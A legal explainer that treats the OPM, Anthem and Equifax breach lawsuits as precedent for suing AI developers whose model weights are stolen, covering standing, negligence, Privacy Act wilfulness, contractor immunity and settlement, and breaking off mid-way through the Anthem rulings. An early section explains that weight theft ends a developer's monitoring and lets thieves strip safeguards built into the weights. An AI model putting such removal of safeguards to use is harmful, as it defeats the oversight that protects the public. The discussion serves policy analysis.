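# Lawsuits over the OPM, Anthem and Equifax breaches as precedent for liability when AI model weights are stolen

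## What was stolen from OPM, Anthem and Equifax, and why does it matter for AI model weights?

When hackers steal personal records in the United States, the people affected often sue the organisation that held the records. Three of the largest of these lawsuits followed breaches that American officials or prosecutors have linked to China. The targets were the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency; Anthem, a health insurer; and Equifax, a credit bureau, which compiles files on how people borrow and repay. The lawsuits began in 2015 and 2017, and the last settled in 2022.

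If a foreign state steals a dangerous AI model and someone later uses it to hurt people, can those people sue the company that lost it? The OPM, Anthem and Equifax cases are among the closest precedents, because in each of them an intruder took something valuable from an organisation, and people outside the organisation asked a court to make it pay for poor security.

The OPM, Anthem and Equifax lawsuits are an imperfect precedent for the theft of AI model weights because the plaintiffs sued over information about themselves. An AI model is not a file on any particular person, and someone injured with the help of a stolen model may never have dealt with the company that trained it.

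### Model weights and weight theft

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and weight theft means copying them without permission. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights in particular. Producing them takes huge amounts of data, engineering and computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model with stolen weights takes far less, with computing power estimated in 2024 to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure of its network, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

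Theft also ends the company's control over who uses the model and how, and the company cannot recall a stolen copy. While the company runs the model on its own servers, it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Thieves would have no reason to do any of this. They would be free of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push developers towards caution, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many safeguards are also in the weights. A thief can therefore try to remove those safeguards.

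Weight theft differs from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's model. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory about distillation by six Chinese companies, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft by anyone as of December 2025, and news reports in 2026 have added none. AI companies do expect attempts. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited from the US intelligence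 services to guard against foreign spies. Both companies reportedly sit at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels for weights, which is meant to stop criminals but not governments. RAND also counted one clear leak of a leading model and arguably a second, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. There is no public evidence that a foreign government was behind either leak.

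### The three intrusions

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described the OPM breach in *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation* (2019), taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as courts do early in a case. Hackers entered the agency's network several times between November 2013 and November 2014. Around May 2014 they logged in with credentials stolen from KeyPoint Government Solutions, a private contractor that did most of the fieldwork for the agency's background checks, and copied almost 21.5 million background investigation records. Near the end of the year they got into another system and took the personnel files of more than four million federal employees.

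The material stolen from OPM included Social Security numbers, birth dates and about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The Social Security numbers belonged to federal workers and applicants, and also to the spouses and cohabitants that anyone seeking a security clearance must list. OPM's investigation files also cover criminal history, finances, and psychological and emotional health, which would be useful to an intelligence service looking for people to recruit or pressure.

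OPM had plenty of warning before the breaches it announced in the summer of 2015. It had already been breached in 2009 and 2012. Its inspector general reported serious weaknesses in its security programme every year from 2007 to 2013, and in 2014 he advised the agency to shut down systems that lacked a valid security authorisation, but OPM kept them running. It also left Social Security numbers unencrypted and did not enforce multifactor authentication, which requires further proof of identity besides a password.

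The intrusion at Anthem overlapped with the one at OPM. In the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Member of Sophisticated China-Based Hacking Group Indicted for Series of Computer Intrusions*, prosecutors allege that a hacking group broke into Anthem and three other American businesses, starting in February 2014. The hackers sent employees tailored emails with a link to a file that, when opened, installed a backdoor, which gave them remote access to the computer. They sometimes waited months before going further. In October and November 2014 they explored Anthem's data warehouse. In January 2015 they packed its contents into encrypted archives, sent these to China through a chain of computers, and deleted archives from Anthem's network to hide what they had done. They allegedly took data on about 78.8 million people: names, birth dates, Social Security and health identification numbers,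 contact details, and employment and income data. The department's list does not include diagnoses or treatment records.

The Equifax hackers got in through an unpatched web server. In March 2017 a flaw became public in Apache Struts, a common framework for building web applications. Equifax used Struts on the online portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit files and did not fix the flaw there, according to the reporters Barrett and Zapotosky, citing the indictment. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, prosecutors say the hackers then used the portal to collect login credentials for the rest of the network. They spent several weeks learning how the databases fitted together and ran about 9,000 queries in all, then compressed the results, split them into smaller files and downloaded them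 to computers abroad. To hide, they routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files every day.

The personal data that consumers sued Equifax over covered nearly half of all Americans. Prosecutors put the number at about 145 million people, while the Federal Trade Commission used 147 million when the company settled in 2019. The hackers also took Equifax's database designs and data compilations, which prosecutors treated as trade secrets in the indictment. Of everything stolen, these are the most like model weights, because they belonged to the company and it had spent money and effort building them.

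The hackers got into all three organizations by ordinary means. They used a contractor's stolen login at OPM, a deceptive email at Anthem and a flaw that Equifax could have patched. Prosecutors nonetheless called the Anthem group's techniques "extremely sophisticated". Both descriptions can be accurate, since a capable attacker doesn't need its best tools to get past weak defenses. In court, plaintiffs will emphasize the weak defenses, while defendants will emphasize the attacker's skill. Stealing weights from a better-defended company might take more skill, which would make the plaintiffs' case harder.

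### How firmly the evidence points to China

The Equifax theft has the firmest link to the Chinese state. On 10 February 2020 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of four men, Wu Zhiyong, Wang Qian, Xu Ke and Liu Lei, whom it identified as members of the 54th Research Institute of the People's Liberation Army, China's military. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that officials called the theft the largest of sensitive personal information by state-sponsored hackers on record. The nine counts include economic espionage, which requires that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. These remain allegations, and they are unlikely ever to be tested at trial because the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

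The Anthem indictment, which became public on 9 May 2019 according to the Washington Examiner's *Chinese national indicted on hacking charges in Anthem breach* (2019), is more guarded. Its four counts charge a Chinese national, Fujie Wang, and an unidentified man listed as John Doe with conspiracy, wire fraud and damage to protected computers, but not espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice described a "China-based" group and said data went to China, but did not say that the group worked for the Chinese government. On that evidence, the Anthem breach was probably a state hack, meaning an intrusion carried out by or for a foreign government.

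The link between China and the OPM breach rests on officials' statements. James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect in June 2015. Four years later, the D.C. Circuit referred only to "cyberattackers" and named no country. William Barr, the Attorney General who announced the Equifax charges, described that theft as part of a wider pattern of Chinese intrusions aimed at Americans' personal data. The OPM theft fits that pattern well, but this is weaker evidence than a charge against named officers.

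Both indictments came too late to shape the civil cases. Anthem agreed to settle in 2017, two years before prosecutors charged anyone, and the judge in the Equifax case gave final approval to the settlement there in January 2020, a few weeks before the charges became public. If people sue over stolen weights, they may likewise have to describe the theft, and the company may have to answer, before the government has said publicly who did it.

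### How a breach lawsuit runs

A breach lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what happened, which laws they say the defendant broke and what they want from the court. These lawsuits are usually class actions, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, because a single victim's losses would rarely cover the cost of a lawyer.

After a large breach, lawyers file many complaints in different cities. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges, can then send all the federal cases to one trial court for the stages before trial. The OPM cases went to Washington, the Anthem cases to California and the Equifax cases to Atlanta. Lawyers then merge the separate complaints, which in the OPM litigation left two. In one, the American Federation of Government Employees, a union, sued on behalf of thirty-eight individuals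 and a proposed class, and sought money from both OPM and KeyPoint. In the other, the National Treasury Employees Union and three of its members sought a declaration that OPM had violated their constitutional rights and an order to repair its security.

Defendants usually respond with a motion to dismiss, a request that the judge end the case before either side has gathered evidence. In federal breach cases, they tend to argue that the plaintiffs lack standing and that the facts in the complaint, even if true, do not amount to a legal claim. Standing is the constitutional requirement that plaintiffs show a concrete injury that is traceable to the defendant and that the court can remedy. At this pleading stage, the judge accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations, but not their legal conclusions, and draws reasonable inferences in their favour. The D.C. Circuit said in the OPM case that plaintiffs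 at this stage need only allege standing plausibly and need not yet prove it by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not.

Even so, the stage can take years. The OPM plaintiffs filed their consolidated complaints in March and June 2016, and the trial judge dismissed both. In June 2019 the appeals court revived the money claims but upheld the dismissal of the Treasury union's constitutional claim. By then five years had passed since the thefts, and no court had decided whether OPM's security was unlawful.

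If a case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The plaintiffs then ask for class certification, the judge's permission to proceed as a class. They must show that the class is too large for separate suits, that its members share common questions, and that the named plaintiffs and their lawyers can fairly represent everyone else. For a class seeking money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones. Breach victims can struggle to meet this requirement, because one person may have lost thousands of dollars to fraud while another lost nothing, and both may have had their data stolen elsewhere.

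Most large breach cases settle before trial, often before the judge has ruled on a contested request to certify a class. The judge then certifies a class for the settlement only and must find the terms fair, reasonable and adequate. Class members who do not opt out receive whatever the settlement offers and give up their own claims.

### The elements of negligence

Plaintiffs who sue private companies over data breaches usually rely on several legal theories at once, nearly always including negligence. Negligence is governed by state law, so the details vary, but its four elements are much the same everywhere. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, that the breach of duty caused harm, and that the harm is a kind the law compensates.

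The claim against KeyPoint in the OPM case shows how the elements apply to a hack. The plaintiffs alleged that because the company held sensitive information, and credentials that gave access to more, it had to protect them (duty). They said its defences "did not conform to recognized industry standards" (breach). Hackers used KeyPoint's stolen credentials to get into OPM's network, and some plaintiffs later found fraudulent charges on their accounts and false tax returns in their names (causation). They sought compensation for those losses and for the money and time they had spent on credit monitoring (damage).

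Whether a duty exists is a question of law, so a judge can settle it on a motion to dismiss. Breach, causation and the size of the losses normally depend on evidence and would go to a jury. Negligence also has a stricter test for causation than the traceability required for standing. The D.C. Circuit noted that a plaintiff can have standing even when the defendant was not the "proximate cause" of the injury, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability, so a plaintiff with standing can still lose on causation. This difference would matter a great deal after a weight theft, because the thief, and perhaps a further user of the stolen model, would be more directly involved in the harm than the company.

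No jury considered any of these elements in the three cases. Anthem settled in 2017, Equifax in 2019, and OPM and KeyPoint in 2022, for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A settlement sets no precedent on whether the defendant did wrong, so the precedents from these cases are mostly rulings at the pleading stage. When a judge let a negligence claim go forward, it meant the plaintiffs could recover under the law if they proved their allegations, but the cases settled before they had to.

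The D.C. Circuit's decision in the OPM case binds the federal trial court in Washington. The trial judges' rulings in the Anthem and Equifax cases bind no other judge, although lawyers in later breach cases can cite them as persuasive. On negligence, federal judges interpret state law as best they can, and a state's supreme court can later interpret it differently.

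## Could the US government and its contractor KeyPoint be sued over the OPM breach?

Both could be sued, according to the D.C. Circuit, the only appeals court that ruled on the question. A trial judge in Washington dismissed every claim against OPM and KeyPoint in September 2017, but the D.C. Circuit revived the claims for money against both in June 2019. It based its decision largely on how much OPM knew about its own security weaknesses and on whether OPM had told KeyPoint to leave open the gaps that the hackers used.

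Unlike Anthem and Equifax, both defendants claimed immunity. The United States has sovereign immunity, so nobody can sue it unless Congress consents by passing a statute. KeyPoint was a private company, but it argued that it shared the government's immunity because it was doing the government's work. An AI developer has no immunity of its own. However, a developer that trains or runs models under a federal contract could make KeyPoint's argument after a weight theft, so it matters why the argument failed.

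### The 2017 dismissal

Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the federal trial court in Washington held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, but the appeals court later reversed that ruling. She also explained why their claims would fail even with standing, and this part of her opinion shows how few ways there are to sue the government over a hack.

The plaintiffs led by the AFGE union sued for breach of contract under the Little Tucker Act, which allows contract claims of up to $10,000 against the United States. They argued that the government had made a binding promise in its standard forms for federal job and security clearance applicants, which state that the information "will be protected from unauthorized disclosure". Judge Jackson rejected the claim because the law already obliged OPM to protect the information, and a promise to do what the law already requires does not create a contract. She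 also found that no official with the power to commit the government had agreed to one.

The plaintiffs also sought an order making OPM fix its security under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which courts review agency actions. A court cannot use that act to grant relief that another statute rules out. The Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies handle records about individuals, lets courts order an agency to correct a record or let someone see it, and Jackson read these as the only orders it allows. A separate statute requires agencies to run a security programme, but in her view it leaves the choice of measures to the agency and gives judges no role.

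That left money damages under the Privacy Act. The plaintiffs accused OPM of disclosing their records without consent, but Jackson rejected this because thieves had taken the records and OPM had not given them to anyone. The plaintiffs also accused OPM of failing to safeguard the records. Jackson agreed that they had alleged wilful misconduct, but found that only two of the thirty-eight named individuals had alleged the kind of financial loss the Act covers, and that neither had connected the loss to the breach.

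On appeal, the AFGE plaintiffs pursued only the safeguards claim against OPM, so Jackson's rulings on contract, disclosure and court-ordered repairs stood. Under the Privacy Act, plaintiffs could win at most compensation from OPM after the breach.

### Ignored warnings and the wilfulness standard

The Privacy Act requires agencies to keep "appropriate administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" against threats they can anticipate. In the same Act, Congress waived the government's immunity from suits for damages when an agency breaks this rule, but only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, the plaintiff suffered actual damages, and those damages resulted from the violation. A plaintiff who cannot meet all three conditions has no claim, and the government also keeps its immunity.

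To show that OPM acted wilfully, a plaintiff must prove more than confused, disjointed or accidental mistakes, but need not prove that OPM wanted the hack to happen. A congressional analysis of the final bill in 1974 described the standard as "only somewhat greater than gross negligence", and gross negligence means extreme carelessness. The D.C. Circuit has expressed the test in three ways. An agency acts wilfully if it flagrantly disregards people's rights under the Act, if it leaves failures in place with no grounds for believing them lawful, or if its conduct is so egregious that anyone doing the same should have known it was unlawful.

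The plaintiffs met this standard mainly with audits by OPM's inspector general. The audits had found that OPM's security policies were badly out of date, that employees could leave remote connections open, that the agency installed security updates late and that it could not detect unauthorised devices on its network. They also criticised its oversight of the systems that contractors ran for it, and the hackers later got in with a contractor's login. OPM also knew it was a target, since it had already suffered two serious breaches and faced at least ten million unauthorised attempts to get into its network every month.

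The worst episode came in 2014, when OPM failed to assess and reauthorise eleven of the twenty-one systems due that year. One of the systems without a valid authorisation provided the platform for about two-thirds of all the agency's information systems. OPM kept the unauthorised systems running against the inspector general's advice, which the D.C. Circuit called unprecedented.

The D.C. Circuit considered that decision to carry on wilful. An agency that overlooks a weakness may only be careless, but on the facts alleged, OPM had a list of its weaknesses, knew that people were trying to exploit them, and did not use the basic remedies available to it. Trial judges had reasoned the same way in two earlier cases, one over a hard drive that the Department of Homeland Security had lost and the other over a laptop and hard drive stolen from the Department of Veterans Affairs. In both, official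 auditors had repeatedly warned the department about its information security.

OPM never had to answer these allegations at trial, where it could have raised some defenses. In 2014 the inspector general improved his rating of OPM's security governance from a "material weakness" to a "significant deficiency" because the agency was planning improvements. The D.C. Circuit gave the year of the shutdown advice, 2014, but not the month, and the hackers got into the background investigation files around May of that year. If the advice came after May, the plaintiffs would have had to rely on the older audits for the largest theft.

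Evidence of ignored warnings would be even more useful against a private company, because plaintiffs suing one usually need to prove only ordinary negligence. An outside audit or internal memo that showed an AI developer its weights were exposed could serve the same purpose as the inspector general's reports, provided the developer owed the injured person a duty of care.

The Privacy Act would not help people harmed after a federal agency lost model weights, because it protects records about individuals. They would need another statute in which Congress has allowed suits against the government. The most likely one is the Federal Tort Claims Act, which permits some claims for wrongs committed by federal employees. Its exceptions include one for discretionary decisions, which might cover a choice about how much to spend on security.

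### Why the hackers did not break the chain of causation

One of the two remaining conditions is actual damages, which covers only proven financial loss. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit accepted several kinds of loss that Jackson had rejected.

Causation was harder to show because OPM had not committed the fraud itself. Hackers had broken in, and somebody had then filed false tax returns and opened accounts in the victims' names. The D.C. Circuit read "as a result of" in the Act to require proximate cause. OPM's conduct had to be a substantial factor in the events that led to the loss, and the loss had to be a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct, but OPM did not have to be the only cause.

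The court held that a hacker's intervention does not break the chain of causation if the defendant's own conduct created a foreseeable risk of hacking. This makes sense, because security safeguards are meant to keep intruders out, and a duty to have them would mean very little if an intrusion excused their absence. OPM's history also made it easy to show that the agency could foresee an attack.

The plaintiffs still had to connect the breach to particular losses, so the D.C. Circuit looked at whether the fraud matched the data. Several plaintiffs had suffered kinds of identity theft that require information like that in OPM's files, such as Social Security numbers and birth dates. Two other federal appeals courts had already used this reasoning. In one case, under Florida law, the plaintiffs alleged that thieves had used the same information that was on a stolen laptop. In the other, under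 Arizona law, the identity fraud started six weeks after the breach, and the plaintiff had never suffered any before.

OPM replied that criminals might have got the same details from another breach. The D.C. Circuit refused to dismiss the case on that ground. It drew on the trial judge's warning in the Equifax litigation that there would be a "perverse incentive" if organisations could escape liability simply because breaches had become so common. The judge in the Anthem case had taken a similar view.

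The opposing argument is serious. Jackson observed that only about twenty plaintiffs in the AFGE complaint alleged any fraud, though the files covered 21.5 million people, and that the incidents had no common pattern. They included a debit card charge, a PayPal payment, a cancelled electricity account and a shopping spree at Best Buy. Nobody had alleged that OPM held the card numbers involved. Judge Williams, who dissented from this part of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, added that about 3.3% of Americans suffer some form of identity theft in an ordinary year. At that rate, around 700,000 of the 21.5 million would have become victims in a year without any hack. The plaintiffs did not allege that people in OPM's files had suffered more fraud than other people.

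These numbers do not show that any particular false tax return came from another source, and at the pleading stage the plaintiffs were entitled to the benefit of the doubt. At trial they would not have been. Proving causation for each person would have been slow and expensive, and many claims might have failed. Someone suing over harm from a stolen AI model would face a similar problem, because the attacker might have used a different model.

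Plaintiffs still rely on the 2019 ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Nemeth-Greenleaf v. United States Office of Personnel Management* describes a newer Privacy Act suit against the agency, in which the plaintiffs cited the breach litigation in September 2025 to support their claims of concrete harm and financial loss. The government again disputed causation, and the judge had not ruled by the end of October 2025.

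### KeyPoint's claim to the government's immunity

The plaintiffs accused KeyPoint of negligence, misrepresentation and concealment, invasion of privacy, breach of contract, and violations of state statutes and of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on consumer reports. A private company would normally have to defend itself against these claims, but KeyPoint claimed derivative sovereign immunity, which protects contractors when they do what the government authorised and directed.

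The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's 1940 decision in *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* A company had built dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government, and landowners sued it because the river then washed away part of their property. The court held that a contractor is not liable for carrying out what Congress has validly authorised, and that any claim the landowners had was against the government.

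The Supreme Court held in *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016) that a contractor cannot use the government's immunity if it breaks the law and ignores the government's instructions. The contractor in that case, a marketing firm working on a Navy recruitment campaign, had allegedly sent text messages to people who had not agreed to receive them, contrary to federal law and the Navy's instructions.

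Jackson thought KeyPoint had stayed within this limit. It had a valid contract, and the plaintiffs had not identified any contract term that KeyPoint had breached. In her view, KeyPoint also could not have violated the Privacy Act, because the Act applies to agencies and not directly to contractors. She also noted that OPM had neither disowned KeyPoint's work nor ended the contract.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this reasoning, and Judge Williams agreed on this point. The court first considered what the government had directed KeyPoint to do. OPM had hired the company to carry out background investigations, but the plaintiffs were suing over KeyPoint's failure to protect its login credentials and network. Even KeyPoint did not argue that OPM had told it to leave those unprotected. KeyPoint also had not given the court its contract, which made it hard to show that OPM had authorised the failure.

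When an agency hires a contractor to run a system of records, the Privacy Act requires the agency to apply the Act's standards to that system, and federal procurement rules put this requirement into effect. KeyPoint therefore had to keep appropriate safeguards, even though nobody could sue it under the Privacy Act itself. The plaintiffs said it had failed to encrypt data, divide up its network, monitor events on its systems and properly supervise a growing workforce. If so, KeyPoint had disobeyed the government's instructions. The D.C. Circuit did not require the plaintiffs to quote a clause from the contract, which KeyPoint had kept out of the record.

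A contractor's immunity comes from the government's, and the D.C. Circuit had just decided that Congress had waived OPM's immunity for this kind of failure. Jackson had relied on a provision that treats contractors' staff as employees of the agency. The D.C. Circuit replied that the provision exists to subject those staff to the Act's criminal penalties, and that it could not have helped KeyPoint anyway because OPM was not immune. The court also noted that neither OPM nor the Justice Department had supported KeyPoint's claim to immunity.

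KeyPoint's immunity depended on whether the government had directed the specific gap in security. If directing the work in general had been enough, almost every government contractor would be immune almost all the time. To claim the same immunity, an AI developer with a defence contract would have to show that officials had chosen or approved the particular arrangement through which the thieves got in. It might be able to do so if the government had reviewed a detailed security plan and the company had followed it exactly.

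Contractors' protection has weakened since 2019. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor "Immunity" Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) explains the court's unanimous decision in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. GEO, which runs immigration detention facilities, said its labour practices there followed the federal immigration agency's instructions. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* gives a contractor "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit". Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* quoted the justices as writing that sovereign immunity "belongs alone to the government".

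A company with true immunity can appeal immediately if a judge refuses to dismiss the case, and so may avoid a trial. After *GEO Group*, a contractor that loses on this point before trial must wait until the case ends to appeal. In the meantime, it will have to hand over documents about its security, which puts more pressure on it to settle.

### Preemption, the defence KeyPoint had not raised

Judge Williams wrote separately that KeyPoint might have a better defence in preemption, where federal law or federal interests displace state law, including state tort claims. Immunity covers only what the government expressly directed, but preemption, as Williams described it, can protect a contractor whenever state law would interfere too much with its work for the government.

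He relied on *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. The father of a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash had sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The Court reasoned that if contractors could be held liable under state law for building what the government had specified, they would refuse the work or charge the government more. State law therefore gives way when it significantly conflicts with a federal interest of this kind, or when it would frustrate the specific objectives of a federal statute.

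Williams thought federal law might preempt the state-law claims against KeyPoint. He reasoned that the government has an obvious interest in how it hires, vets and protects its own employees, and in how it weighs the cost of securing their data against the harm of losing it. In the Privacy Act, Congress had already told agencies to apply the Act's standards to their contractors, and made agencies liable if they failed to. If fifty states could add their own liability, contractors would raise their prices and the agencies would pay more. He called this "a plausible argument", but the judges did not decide it because KeyPoint had not made it on appeal. The majority said KeyPoint had instead cited preemption cases as though they were about immunity.

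The analogy with *Boyle* is imperfect because the government had chosen the helicopter's design in that case, so holding the manufacturer liable under state law would have meant ruling against the government's choice. Nobody has suggested that OPM chose KeyPoint's weak security. A negligence claim over the stolen credentials would, if anything, have pushed KeyPoint towards the security standard that OPM was supposed to impose on it.

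The Supreme Court took up a similar question in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, decided in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes the case in *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*. In 2016 a suicide bomber who worked for Fluor, a military contractor, wounded Winston Hencely, a service member, at an American base in Afghanistan. Like the OPM plaintiffs, Hencely sued a contractor over an attack someone else carried out, claiming negligence under South Carolina law.

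A lower court had held that federal law displaced Hencely's claims because they arose from wartime activity, even though he alleged that Fluor had violated the military's instructions. The Supreme Court reversed because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. According to Oyez, the vote was 6–3 and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the majority opinion. The law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al*, reads the decision as limiting *Boyle* to cases where the government directed the conduct that the plaintiff is suing over.

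On that reading, *Boyle* would not have protected KeyPoint. If preemption does not protect a contractor on a military base in a war zone, it is hard to see why it should protect a company that ran background checks. A narrower argument might survive, because *Hencely* was about federal interests that the lower court had inferred from an exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act. A contractor could still argue, as KeyPoint eventually did, that the Privacy Act itself leaves no room for state claims over federal personnel records. That argument would not help an AI company whose model weights were stolen, because the Privacy Act does not cover them.

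### Why the union's constitutional claim failed

The National Treasury Employees Union and three of its members sued separately and did not ask for money. They claimed a constitutional right to informational privacy and sought a declaration, an order to repair OPM's security, and free credit monitoring for life. If they had won, judges would have gained a power to supervise federal cybersecurity that Judge Jackson had not found anywhere else in the law.

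But the Supreme Court has never confirmed that such a right exists. In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), about a New York database of drug prescriptions, it mentioned an interest in "avoiding disclosure of personal matters" and then upheld the database. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), about background checks on people working for the space agency, it assumed for the sake of argument that the right existed and found no violation. Several other federal appeals courts do recognise one, but the union could not cite any case in which a court had found a violation because a thief took the information, since every successful claim had involved the government disclosing it.

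The D.C. Circuit therefore held that any such right protects people only against intentional disclosures or something equivalent. It also reasoned that OPM held the files as an employer, and that the Constitution leaves the government more freedom in managing its own staff than in exercising power over the public. The court added that Congress had already provided a remedy in the Privacy Act, and that judges would have nothing to guide them on technical details, such as whether the Constitution requires 256-bit encryption keys or only 128-bit ones.

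The union also relied on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The government has a constitutional duty to protect people from others when it has taken away their freedom to protect themselves, as it does with prisoners. In a law review article, Michael Froomkin extended this idea to data. He argued that once the state holds someone's information, that person can no longer protect it, so the state should have to. Jackson described the article as the only source the plaintiffs had offered for a duty to protect data.

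The D.C. Circuit answered that the union's members had voluntarily applied for government jobs and submitted their information as part of the application. It relied on a case in which the Supreme Court had refused to find a constitutional duty to provide a safe workplace for a city sanitation worker who died on the job. This reasoning fits the union's members well enough, but it fits less well for the spouses and cohabitants whose Social Security numbers were in the files because someone else had applied for a clearance. The court did not consider them separately.

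The judges said they were troubled by the allegations about OPM's security, and they unanimously rejected the constitutional claim.

### From the appeal to the settlement

The case went back to Jackson, who made clear she wanted the parties to settle. At a hearing in December 2019 she said the case "cries out for ADR" (alternative dispute resolution, such as mediation). In January 2020 she sent the parties to Lawrence Stengel, a retired federal judge.

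KeyPoint had meanwhile followed Judge Williams's suggestion. According to the parties' *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release of Claims* (2022), it filed a brief on 17 January 2020 arguing that the Privacy Act preempted the state claims against it. The plaintiffs responded in February and KeyPoint replied in March, but Jackson never ruled on the argument.

The talks were slow. Mealey's (2021), a legal news service, reported that the parties told the court on 19 March 2021 that they had reached a tentative settlement and needed more time to finish it. The talks then stalled again, and later that year a serving judge, John Bates, gave the parties his view of the disputed points. One of the hardest questions was whom to include, since the Privacy Act compensates only people who lost money and the breach had affected more than 21 million. In May 2022 the parties signed a $63 million agreement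 limited to people with financial losses, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave it preliminary approval in June (*In re US Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*, 2022).

In their *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for an Order Granting Preliminary Approval* (2022), the plaintiffs' lawyers explained why they had settled. They were asking Jackson to approve a compromise, which gave them a reason to stress the weaknesses of their case, but the problems they described were real.

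Secrecy was the plaintiffs' greatest problem. OPM had told the court that the state secrets privilege would probably apply to classified information about the breach. This privilege allows the government to withhold evidence if revealing it would endanger national security, and in some cases a judge must dismiss the lawsuit because neither side can argue it fairly without that evidence. The plaintiffs' memorandum noted that only OPM had access to the technical details of its defences. The plaintiffs would have needed those details to answer OPM's argument that nobody could have stopped such a sophisticated attack. They had relied heavily for their facts on a 231-page report that a House of Representatives committee published in 2016.

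The same problem could arise after a weight theft. The government can claim the privilege in a lawsuit between private parties, and intelligence agencies might know more than anyone else about how a foreign state got in. The privilege might prevent a company from using that evidence to show that its attacker was unstoppable, or a plaintiff from using it to show the opposite.

The case against KeyPoint depended on the allegation that the hackers had used a KeyPoint login to enter OPM's network. The plaintiffs would have had to prove how the hackers got that login and what KeyPoint could have done to prevent it. In 2016, KeyPoint's lawyer argued that the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone took the login from KeyPoint. The company also invoked the economic loss rule, a state-law rule that often bars negligence claims for purely financial harm.

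KeyPoint, by then called Peraton Risk Decision, agreed to pay $3 million of the settlement, and the government agreed to pay the other $60 million. Both denied wrongdoing. KeyPoint's motion to dismiss was still pending when they signed, so Jackson had not decided whether federal law displaced the negligence claim or whether the economic loss rule barred it.

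## What legal duties did courts find that Anthem and Equifax owed the people whose data was stolen?

Anthem and Equifax were private companies and could not claim immunity, so their cases depended on whether the law required them to protect the data. No general federal statute lets people sue a company for weak data security, so the plaintiffs relied mostly on state law.

The judge in the Anthem case allowed claims based on contracts and consumer-protection statutes to proceed but dismissed the only negligence claim she considered. The Equifax judge dismissed the contract claims but held that Equifax owed the people in its files a duty of care, because it knew of a serious risk and did too little about it. Less than four months later, Georgia's highest court rejected a principle he had relied on.

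### The ten test claims against Anthem

By May 2016 the Anthem litigation had grown to 127 cases, with claims under the laws of several states. Lucy Koh, the federal trial judge overseeing it, limited the motions to dismiss to ten claims. The plaintiffs and the insurers each chose five.

In her February 2016 ruling in *In re Anthem, Inc. Data Breach Litigation*, Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the warnings that the plaintiffs said Anthem had not heeded. A breach in 2009 had exposed the information of about 600,000 customers. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services fined the company $1.7 million for security failings under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. In 2014 the government told health companies to expect attacks and advised them to encrypt their data and strengthen their passwords. After the theft Anthem hired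 the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and according to the plaintiffs, Mandiant's report found that Anthem had not taken reasonable measures.

Facts like these suit a negligence claim, but the only negligence claim among the ten came under the law of Indiana, Anthem's home state. Only Indiana's attorney general can enforce the state's data breach statute. In *Pisciotta* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers Indiana concluded that people could not bring their own negligence claims over a breach, reasoning that the legislature would have been clearer if it had wanted such lawsuits. Koh followed *Pisciotta* and dismissed the claim permanently.

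The plaintiffs pointed out that Indiana amended the statute in 2009 to require reasonable procedures for protecting personal information. Koh replied that the legislature had still left enforcement to the attorney general, presumably knowing about *Pisciotta*. The plaintiffs also argued that Indiana courts sometimes allow negligence claims based on a statute that does not itself provide for private lawsuits. Koh did not dispute this, but she thought a federal judge in another state should prefer the narrower reading of Indiana law. Her decision therefore reflects both Indiana's policy and her own caution, and the Indiana Supreme Court could still disagree with it. Because she found no right to sue, she did not consider whether Anthem had been careless.

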